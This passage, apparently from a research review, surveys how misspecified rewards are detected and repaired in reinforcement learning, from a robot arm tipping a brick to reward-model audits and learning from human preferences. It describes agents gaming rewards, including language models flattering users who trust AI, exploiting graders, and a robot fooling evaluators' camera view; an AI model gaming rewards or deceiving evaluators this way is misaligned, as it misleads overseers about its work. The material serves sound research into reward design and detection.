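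Predicting a specific error is harder. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. Sometimes the practitioners saw only the reward functions, and sometimes they also saw a score for how well each one agreed with a person's ranking of sample behaviours. Their success rate at choosing rewards that trained good agents was 41% higher with the score. The faults were detectable before any training, but practitioners often couldn't spot them by reading four numbers. A score like this also depends on which behaviours are in the sample, which would probably not have included a tipped brick if nobody had thought of one.

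Hindsight makes these errors look easier to foresee than they were. Anyone who hears about the brick learns immediately that the measuring point matters. Before the experiment, it was one detail among many, along with the size of the box around the brick, the shape of the distance rewards and the physics of the fingers. People also retell the stories that have short explanations, which probably makes reward errors in general look simpler than they are.

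A fair test would have designers list the ways an agent might exploit their reward, then train the agent and compare its behavior with the list. Neither Booth and colleagues nor Muslimani and colleagues did this. In a world as small as the Hungry Thirsty grid, however, a computer can calculate the optimal policy directly, so designers don't have to imagine it. P25 could have found out that the agent would stay at the water without training it.

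## How are such errors found?

A computer can calculate the optimal policy for a 16-cell grid, but not for a robot arm or a car, which can be in far too many different situations. So designers of larger systems have to test a reward function on a limited number of behaviours. Some tests take only arithmetic and can be done before training. Others need a trained agent, and these can catch errors that nobody imagined, but only if the agent happens to exploit them.

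### Comparing a crash with a parked car

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks for reward functions. Four look for definite faults: shaping rewards without a safety guarantee, a ranking of behaviours that people would reject, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes that show up in learned behaviour. The other four look for warning signs: leaving out an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort; counting an outcome twice, as when a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car; design by trial and error; and an incomplete description of the task. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied in depth, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

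To check the ranking of behaviours, they compared two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine published rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less.)

A reward function can score a crash above staying parked if it rewards progress along the way and its crash penalty is too small to cancel that reward. One published reward function quoted by Knox and colleagues gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision. A car that drives at top speed for eleven steps and then crashes scores 1, while a parked car scores 0. Knox and colleagues calculated these returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in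 training. Discounting would usually make the problem worse, because the crash penalty comes last and is discounted most.

The two remaining rewards failed the check on risk. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving then has a higher return than parking as long as the car completes more than five trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, this threshold is one crash every 55 km. The designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 50 to about 500,000 to make parking better for any car that crashes more than once in 500,000 km.

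Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with accident statistics. None required safer driving than a drunk American aged 16 or 17 manages. Even under the strictest, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated those teenagers do. The estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

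A car with a huge crash penalty might learn to stay parked, because an untrained car crashes constantly. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They also warn about clipping, in which the training software limits every reward to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision shrinks to the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

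These checks need the complete reward function and a few hours of work. They catch wrong weights well but are less effective for open-ended questions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in a domain as complex as driving, nobody can manually verify that a reward encourages no undesired behaviour.

### Ranking sample behaviours

The method used to compare the crash with the parked car works for any task. A person ranks a few behaviours from best to worst, calculates the return of each, and checks whether the returns produce the same ranking. Knox knows of no more powerful method for finding faults in a reward function.

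Suppose the designers of the brick experiment had tried this on the Grasp task, which gives 1 point for each step when the brick passes the height test. The timings are the invented ones used earlier.

| Behaviour | Designer's ranking | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Held brick: the arm lifts the brick at step 40 and holds it | best | 110 |
| Failed lift: the fingers slip off the brick | worst (tie) | 0 |
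| Tipped brick: the arm turns the brick over at step 20 | worst (tie) | 130 |

If the designers compare only the held brick and the failed lift, the reward passes, since the held brick scores 110 and the failed lift scores 0. Adding more ordinary behaviours, such as a late lift or a brick dropped halfway through, would not reveal the error, because the height test scores them all correctly. The error appears only if the designers include the tipped brick, and if they had thought of that, they would probably have fixed the height test already.

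Muslimani and colleagues turned this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It takes every pair of behaviours that the person has compared:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number that they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking.

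With only the held brick and the failed lift, the coefficient is 1. With the tipped brick included, one pair agrees, one is reversed and one ties only in the designer's ranking, so the coefficient drops to 0. If the arm in the sample instead takes until step 60 to tip the brick, tipping earns 90, less than holding, and the coefficient is 0.82, which looks fairly good. The designer would learn more from the individual returns, because 90 points for a brick the arm isn't holding is obviously wrong.

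The method also covers gambles. If a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, a car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 4, which is better than staying parked. Muslimani and colleagues assume that a person would rather stay parked. The reward function and the person agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67.

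In one study, this coefficient helped practitioners choose between reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time on average. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. Three practitioners made no mistakes even without the coefficient or the plot.

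The practitioners had an unusually reliable ranking because it was based on the number of steps without hunger, which is the task's own measure of success. In a real project, an expert would have to watch the behaviours and rank them, and the study didn't count the time this takes. The expert may not need to rank many, though. In this small world, coefficients based on 12 behaviours correlated strongly with coefficients based on 1,200.

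*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. A human expert had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the practitioners could watch 15 of those pairs. Everyone saw the return of both clips in each pair, but only six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With so few people, the true difference could be much smaller. The practitioners who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the work remained slow.

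### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If a trustworthy reward function already exists, a computer can compare a new one with it directly. This is useful when the trustworthy one takes too many resources to use at every training step, or when researchers want to know how well a method for learning rewards works on a task where they know the right answer.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance for this purpose called EPIC. A simple comparison of numbers would be misleading, because potential-based shaping and rescaling can change every reward without changing which policy is best. EPIC therefore first replaces each reward function R with a standard version:

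R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are a state, an action and the next state. S, A and S′ are randomly drawn ones, and E is the average over them. If shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the first term, it subtracts the same amount from the first average, so the two cancel. The other terms cancel the remaining effects of shaping in the same way.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.2.

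The EPIC distance between two reward functions can reveal errors that training would miss. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, two rewards for a grid world lead to the same best route if the agent always moves where it intends to, but the distance between them is 0.27. On slippery ground, one of the rewards makes a detour worthwhile because it penalises falling off a cliff.

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, called Mirage, to make their own method fail. In the task, an agent must move around a wall to a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with an ordinary reward model learned from examples. The first three columns of numbers give the EPIC distance to the true reward for three sources of sample transitions. The last column gives the true return of agents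 trained on each reward, where a number closer to zero is better.

| Reward | Random moves | Expert | Mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned reward model | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Measured on random moves, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than the learned model does, although agents trained on it do far worse. A distance of 0.017 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9994. Random movement rarely reaches the bad spot, and an expert has no reason to go there. The mixture of expert and random moves reaches it often enough to reveal the error, because the expert's moves lead around the wall and the random ones then stray from the expert's path. The tipped brick is a similar case, since the height test presumably gave the right result for every brick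 that stayed upright.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between the wrong reward and the true one limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong one. The limit is proportional to a factor K, which grows when optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the sample used to compute the distance. If the best policy under the wrong reward stays at a spot that makes up one in 10,000 sampled transitions, K is at least about 10,000 and the limit is too loose to be useful.

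*STARC* criticises EPIC for giving no guarantee about the worst-case loss when measured relative to the range of possible returns. EPIC also ignores how the environment works, which helps if the designer doesn't know where people will use the reward, but makes it less precise for one known environment. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that calculating EPIC exactly requires every possible transition, so this is feasible only in small environments, and in larger ones it has to be estimated from samples.

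### Showing designers where their reward misleads

A designer usually tests a reward in a few typical environments and later discovers others where it fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for such environments during development.

One method builds on *Inverse Reward Design*, which treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the environments they had in mind. The program keeps a collection of possible true rewards consistent with everything the designer has written so far. It then searches for a new environment in which the designer's next revision would narrow this collection the most. The designer watches what the robot would do there and revises the reward, and the program repeats the search.

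He and Dragan tried this with a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution each wrote rewards for environments the program proposed, environments chosen at random and the most crowded environments. In new environments, the rewards written for the program's proposals led to the fewest violations, such as collisions, stopping or driving off the road.

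The crowded environments were less useful than one might expect, probably because the experts had already dealt with crowding in earlier versions. Some of the informative environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

The method needs a simulator, a realistic set of environments and a lot of computing, because the program has to plan the car's behaviour for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. Even then, it may miss the exceptions. With the brick, it might have varied the starting positions and proposed a brick that starts upside down, which would earn points before the arm moved. But the program picks environments where its candidate rewards disagree. If every candidate used the same wrong point on the brick, they would all agree about an upside-down brick, and there would be no particular reason for the program to propose one.

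### Watching what the agent does

Popov and colleagues learned about the tipped brick because an agent did it. People watching a trained agent can find errors without listing the possibilities in advance, as long as they recognise bad behaviour. Training helps because it searches efficiently for behaviours with a high return, including any that exploit an error in the reward.

Testing a reward by training an agent on it and observing the agent's behavior takes a lot of compute, and the result can mislead. If the agent behaves badly, the fault may lie in the learning algorithm and not in the reward. If it behaves well, the reward may still be wrong about everything except the best option. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes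 to C when the user would prefer B.

To tell a faulty reward from a poor learner, Knox and colleagues recommend imagining the observed behaviour changed just enough to remove the bad part, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. For example, an arm on the Stack task that tips the brick at step 20 earns 32.5 points, but it would earn nothing from the height test if it made the same movements and the brick stayed upright. The comparison exposes the loophole even though stacking the bricks would earn more than either version.

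Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect the designers had found and removed them by trial and error. Subtler loopholes can remain, such as a reward for staying in the centre of the track, which kept one team's cars from taking the fastest line through a corner.

### Keeping a second score

People can't watch every episode, so designers also need a measure of success that the agent never trains on. He and Dragan used seven such tests, including ones for collisions and for leaving the road, and kept them out of the rewards. They point out that the tests cover only part of what can go wrong. For example, a car that follows too closely passes all seven.

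The second score is most useful when compared with the return on the specified reward. If a car keeps crashing despite a high return, the reward is probably misspecified, but if the return is low, the car may not have learned enough yet. Knox and colleagues found that only three of eight driving papers with shaping rewards reported the return, so readers of the other five can't tell whether a car crashed because of its reward or its training.

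Knox suggests plotting the proxy reward and the true reward throughout training. A growing gap between them is a warning that a rising proxy reward may not reflect progress on the objective. Such a plot would have revealed the problem with the Riverraid agents of Pan and colleagues, whose true reward eventually fell with longer training.

The second score has to measure success differently from the reward. If Popov and colleagues had counted a grasp as successful whenever the point on the brick used in the reward was 3 cm high, tipping the brick would have raised both scores. Tipping would not have raised a score based on the height of the brick's lowest point.

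### Detecting bad policies without the true reward

Sometimes no second score is available, or it arrives too late. For example, a city may not learn the political consequences of its epidemic policy for months. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a program can recognise a bad policy by comparing it with a trusted one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not excellent.

The Polynomaly test measures how well detectors identify problematic policies by comparing them with a trusted policy. Researchers trained policies of different sizes on five faulty rewards, and one researcher labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, leaving out the unclear cases. A detector runs the unknown policy and measures at regular intervals how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. Detectors measure this difference by Jensen–Shannon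 divergence or Hellinger distance, and use either its average or its range over an episode.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and type of error | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
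| Highway merge, wrong weight | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, scope too narrow | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weight | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost missing | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60% on at least one task. The range-based detector does best on the epidemic task and worst on the highway task where the reward's scope is too narrow, so a designer who doesn't know what the error is can't choose the right detector in advance. The scores are also less precise than they look, because 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies give only 21 pairs to compare. A score of 81.0% means that the detector got 17 of them right.

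A more basic weakness is that these detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, not how bad it is. They may therefore flag a policy that solves the task in a new and better way. Pan and colleagues warn that if designers add a detector to the training objective, the policy will be optimised against it, so the detector would have to be hard to fool.

### Prompts that describe the loophole

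With language models, prompt optimisation can produce a written description of a loophole in the reward. Reinforcement learning stores what a model has learned in billions of numbers that nobody can read, whereas prompt optimisation improves the model's written instructions instead. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) found in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* that instructions optimised for a faulty reward often describe how to exploit it.

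GEPA is a method for improving the instructions given to a model. One model carries out a batch of tasks with the current instructions. A stronger model reads the answers and their rewards, then writes a new version of the instructions. If the new version leads to higher rewards on the same batch, the program adds it to a pool. After many rounds, the program selects the version with the highest average reward.

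Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with known loopholes:

- Multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward goes to the hinted answer when there is one.
- Conversations with simulated users who hold delusional beliefs. The reward favours agreeing with users who trust AI and giving sensible answers to sceptical ones.
- A word puzzle in which the model must criticise its own solution. The grader reads this criticism, so an honest model lowers its own score.

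They also trained the same model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, then used another model to look for descriptions of the loophole in the optimised instructions and in the trained model's reasoning before it answered. Among models that exploited the reward often, the instructions described the loophole more consistently than the reasoning did. This makes sense for loopholes this simple, since a model can agree with a trusting user without first writing down why, whereas a model following instructions won't use the loophole unless they spell it out.

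The method can miss loopholes. If the model already exploits the reward without being told to, the instructions don't need to mention the exploit, as happened in an early version of the word puzzle. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so the method may miss loopholes that take more practice to exploit. The models writing the instructions also seemed unlikely to suggest cheating on their own, and most of the experiments explicitly asked them to. For loopholes that require reasoning, such as complicated tricks in programming tasks, Biddulph and Carroll don't expect the instructions to reveal more than the model's own reasoning does.

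The model that looked for descriptions had been told which loophole to look for, which a real developer wouldn't know. But a developer who read "agree with users who trust AI" in a set of instructions would probably notice that something was wrong. Prompt optimisation also needs few enough answers from the model that developers can run it before the real training. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many.

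### Auditing reward models and graders

Researchers can test a reward model on pairs of answers when they already know which answer in each pair is better. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 such pairs, each containing a good answer and a bad one designed to look equally good. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the results. The remaining 419 pairs came from an existing collection.

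The flaws follow 13 patterns, such as citing a fake authority, leaving out a necessary step in an argument, or answering a slightly different question. Liu and colleagues tested eight publicly available reward models. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Results on some individual patterns were much worse than the averages. One model with 3 billion parameters scored 74.2% overall and was right about every pair in one category of broken reasoning. But when the flaw was the removal of necessary caveats, it scored the good answer higher in only 21.4% of pairs. A language model trained on its scores would probably learn to sound too certain. The worst category therefore matters more than the average to someone about to optimise against a reward model. Larger models were not always better either, as a reward model with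 20 billion parameters did worse overall than one with 3 billion from another family.

When the grader is a language model, developers can have stronger models check its decisions, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for medical answers. Developers can also change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and see whether the verdict changes. In the word puzzle, Biddulph and Carroll calculated the true reward partly by having a model judge the solution with all commentary removed. If a solution passes with its commentary and fails without it, the grader is responding to the commentary.

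An audit of a programming task has to cover the whole environment as well as the tests. The leaked fixes that Gui describes were in the project's history, so they could have been there even if every test was correct. Biddulph and Carroll suggest running prompt optimisation on a task before using it for training, so that developers can remove accidental hints or filter what the grader reads. They have not shown that this works on a large collection of real tasks. Kouremetis checked every cybersecurity run individually, which is thorough but would be hard to do for the far larger number of runs in training.

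### When the check contains the same mistake

Popov and colleagues assumed that a brick could be 3 cm high only if it was held. A designer who made the same assumption would leave the tipped brick out of a ranking, see no need for a second measure of height, and choose sample transitions in which the brick stays upright. The reward would then pass all three checks, and the designer would trust it more than before. Gleave and colleagues similarly write that any method that tests a reward only by its outputs "only has predictive power on transitions visited during testing".

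Asking more people to look for errors helps only if they think differently from each other. If each of five reviewers has an independent 10% chance of thinking of the tipped brick, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If they all learned the task from the same description and picture an arm trying to lift the brick, that chance may stay close to 10%. Sets of known flaws have the same weakness, since RewardHackBench can't reveal a flaw outside the thirteen patterns it includes.

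Designers can reduce the problem by sampling actual behaviour instead of imagining examples. Muslimani and colleagues collected behaviour from agents partly trained on various rewards, and Gleave and colleagues mixed expert moves with random ones. An arm that is still learning to reach for the brick could easily knock it over, so such a sample might well include a tipped brick.

Another option is to train an agent briefly and have a person watch the episodes with the highest returns. In the Grasp example, those would be the episodes in which the arm tips the brick. In the Stack task, this method would work only early in training, because once the arm can stack, its successful episodes have higher returns than the ones in which it tips the brick.

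## How can a misspecified reward be repaired or replaced?

The simplest repair is to rewrite the faulty condition in the reward. A designer can also reward only the final result, treat the written reward as evidence of what they meant, or let people judge the behaviour. If the reward stays imperfect, limiting how hard the system exploits it may still help.

### Patching the brick reward

Krakovna and colleagues suggest two more conditions for the finished stack, besides the red brick's bottom face being high off the floor. The red brick's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should be aligned with the top of the blue brick.

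To look for remaining loopholes, suppose that both bricks are 2 cm tall, 3.2 cm wide and 6.4 cm long, and that the arm earns 1 point per step when all three conditions hold. A brick's bottom face is 2 cm above the table both when the brick is stacked on the other and when it lies upside down on the table, so height alone can't distinguish the two cases.

| What the arm does with the red brick | Bottom face at 2 cm or higher | Top face above bottom face | Faces aligned |
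|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks it on the blue brick | yes | yes | yes |
| Turns it upside down on the table | yes | no | no |
| Props it against the blue brick at 45° | yes | yes | no |
| Holds it 10 cm above the blue brick | yes | yes | depends |
| Rests it on the studs without pressing | yes | yes | depends |

The last two rows depend on what the program counts as aligned. If it compares only horizontal positions, the arm can hold the brick in the air and collect the full reward. If the designer also limits the vertical gap to 2 mm, the arm can hold the brick 1 mm above its place and never let go. Also requiring the hand to move away prevents this. A brick that rests loosely on the studs may still pass, and the designer has to decide whether that counts as stacked.

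In the original experiment, the fault was in the reward for grasping. The alignment condition doesn't help there, because the arm may hold the brick anywhere. The other new condition, that the brick's top face be above its bottom face, helps but isn't enough. A brick propped up at 70° or more meets it, and the centre of its bottom face is over 3 cm high, so it would earn the grasping reward without being grasped. Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point, instead of the centre of its bottom face, prevents this.

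Patching the reward was enough for Popov and colleagues, whose final policy stacked the bricks reliably. They worked in a simulator, where failed attempts do little harm, and it is easy to see that a flipped brick isn't stacked. Patching is a poor strategy when failures are harmful or hard to recognise, since the designer usually learns of the next loophole only after the system has used it.

Patches also make training harder, because each added condition lowers the chance of getting the reward by accident. A robot arm that moves at random already had almost no chance of stacking a brick.

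### Rewarding only the result

An agent rewarded only for finishing the task gets no reward for stopping halfway, but it may never finish and so never receive any reward. Popov and colleagues addressed this problem by starting episodes close to success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced another solution, in which the agent learns from a failed attempt by treating the outcome it reached as the goal.

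The policy's input includes a goal, such as a target position for a block. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), the reward is 0 when the goal is met and −1 otherwise. Suppose an arm has to push a block to point A, but after 50 steps the block is at point B. The arm has earned −1 at every step, the same as if it had done nothing. The algorithm then stores the episode again with B as the goal and recalculates the rewards. The steps with the block at B now earn 0, so the arm has a successful example of pushing a block to B. After many such examples, the policy can learn how the right movements depend on the goal, and the arm can then push the block to A as well.

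*Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes a version in which the algorithm stores several extra copies of each step. For each copy, it picks a goal at random from the states that the agent reached later in the same episode. This works only with algorithms that can learn from stored experience, including the one used for the bricks.

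With this method, a simulated robot arm learned to push, slide, and pick up and place objects from sparse rewards alone. The same learning algorithm failed without it. The pick-and-place policy also worked on a physical robot without further training.

With hindsight replay, the agent still has to reach something useful by accident. If the arm never lifts a block, all its substitute goals are positions on the table, and it learns nothing about lifting. The original researchers helped the arm with pick-and-place by starting some episodes from favourable states. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out that help, and hindsight replay then failed every time on one of the three tasks, apparently pick-and-place.

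The designer still has to define success. In that comparison, an object counted as at its goal if it was within 5 cm. This is reasonable for pushing a block across a table but would be useless for stacking. With the brick sizes above, a red brick standing on the table right beside the blue one is only 3.8 cm from its stacked position, so it would pass the test. The test also ignores which way up the object is. A designer can tighten these conditions, but nobody knows how to write the test for a goal such as giving a helpful answer to a medical question.

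### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot could also allow for its reward being wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The robot uses this assumption to infer, from the written reward, which rewards the designer might have meant.

The method describes behaviour by a list of features, such as the number of steps on grass, dirt and lava. A reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of the behaviour that the written reward w̃ produces in the training environment. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is proportional to

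exp(β w·φ̃).

The product w·φ̃ is how good the resulting behaviour really is. The number β describes how skilled the designer is, from 0 for someone who picks rewards at random to very large values for someone who nearly always picks the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, and Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ̃) over every reward the designer could have written. Without Z(w), the robot would favour weights that make every behaviour look good.

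Alice, the designer who forgot about lava, tested her robot on ground without any. The lava count is therefore zero for every reward she could have written, so the lava weight has no effect on either exp(β w·φ̃) or Z(w). Whatever lava weight she chose, the robot learns nothing about lava from her reward and remains as uncertain about it as before.

The robot's behaviour also depends on how it plans under this uncertainty. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and the robot considers lava rewards of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The short route takes 10 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 14 steps and avoids it. The short route scores −10 on average and the detour scores −14, so a robot that maximises the average score walks through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. The short route could score as low as −20, so the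 robot takes the detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground but had been absent from the training map. A robot that used the method crossed lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This also held in a harder version in which the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a program that first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target. The other robot faced a harder inference problem, because it had to use a weighted sum of the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned on the sorted squares.

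The researchers chose the rewards themselves or generated them at random instead of getting them from human designers, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model of the designer is realistic. The model assumes that the designer's reward works well in training and that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind. But in the Hungry Thirsty study, more than half the experts wrote a reward that failed in at least one of the environments it was meant for.

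The flipped brick is another case where the assumption fails. The arm could already flip the brick in the training environment, and for the Grasp task that may well have been the best policy under the faulty reward. If so, the method would treat flipping as evidence of what the designers wanted. In an approximation the paper uses, the method works as if the robot had seen β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces, which here would be β demonstrations of flipping a brick.

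A robot that cautiously avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give as an example. They expect that the robot will need to ask its designer further questions. The method also has to solve planning problems during inference, which limits it to small environments.

### Learning the reward from people

Most people could tell from a short video that a flipped brick isn't stacked, even if they hadn't anticipated the flip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of judgement to replace the written reward.

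As an agent acts, a person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices. The agent trains on the predicted reward, which changes its behaviour and produces new clips to compare. These steps run at the same time, so the reward model keeps improving as the agent learns.

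To turn choices into rewards, the method adds up the predicted rewards in each clip. If the totals are A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ).

With totals of 3 and 2, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the actual choices. Because people make mistakes, the method also assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

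On simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to train agents that performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score with a similar algorithm, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In less than an hour, the researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

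The main cost is human labor, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about 5 hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

People also have to keep comparing the agent's behaviour throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning, the reward model was accurate only for early behaviour. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

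### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its empty hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The evaluators preferred these clips, and the reward model learned to reward them. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

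This is very similar to the flipped brick, except that the error came from a person judging from a misleading angle rather than a program measuring the wrong point. Learning from people had moved the error from the reward's code to the evaluators' view, so the researchers had to patch the view instead. Assuming that 10% of answers are random doesn't help, because that accounts for carelessness, whereas an illusion can fool every evaluator in the same way.

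Even if people never made a mistake, the reward model would have to generalise from a limited number of clips. Fluri and colleagues proved that a low average error on the training data doesn't rule out a large loss after optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward falls when a language model optimises a reward model too far.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations has a related problem, because the program needs a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. If it assumes that people act almost optimally, it might conclude that someone who puts off a dentist's appointment for months likes having toothache. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely right. They cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the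 inferred reward, though a more accurate model reduced them.

Reward models have an advantage over written rewards because the designer doesn't need to predict a loophole, as long as someone recognises it when it appears. But this depends on people being able to see what the system did, which is easy when it does a backflip and hard when it writes a long legal argument.

### Patching a reward model

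When a reward model makes a known mistake, developers usually collect examples of the mistake and train the model further. Liu and colleagues propose a quicker method, HARVE, which edits the model directly.

Many reward models turn an answer into a long list of numbers h and score it as w·h, a weighted sum with fixed weights w. HARVE takes pairs of answers in which the reward model scored the bad one higher. It averages the difference in h between the bad and good answers to find a direction associated with these errors, then removes the component of w in that direction. As a simplified example, suppose h has two numbers, one for sound reasoning and one for a confident tone, and w is (3, 2). If the bad answers differ from the good ones only in tone, HARVE changes w to (3, 0), and tone no longer affects the score. The actual method handles three or four kinds of flaw at once and often subtracts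 somewhat more than the full component.

Liu and colleagues tested it on eight reward models, targeting the kinds of flaw that each model handled worst. For the targeted flaws, the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher rose from 62% to 86%, averaged over the models. These figures come from their results table and imply a gain of 24 points, but their text reports 21.1. Further training on the same examples, mixed with ordinary ones, raised the share to only about 70%.

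HARVE needs little data, since it found the directions from fewer than 160 pairs. But in practice the directions overlap, so removing one can also remove something useful. For three of the eight models, performance on the untargeted flaws fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points. On a separate benchmark, one model's accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat questions but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

The method works only if developers can see and change the reward model's weights. It also needs examples of each flaw, so it is a patch, like the extra conditions for the brick. Liu and colleagues haven't trained a language model on an edited reward model. The new scores may be harder to exploit, or the language model may learn to exploit a different flaw.

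### Discounting rewards that are uncertain

If designers don't know where the errors are, they can make the agent wary of rewards that look unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value estimates side by side and also collects reward ratings from several annotators. The agent then scores each action by

μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)).

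Here μ is the average estimated value, σₘ is how much the estimates disagree, and σₕ is how much the annotators disagree. The designer chooses the weights λ, α and β. If an action has an estimated value of 8 and the uncertainty term λ(ασₘ + βσₕ) is 3, its score is 2, so the agent prefers an action known to be worth 5.

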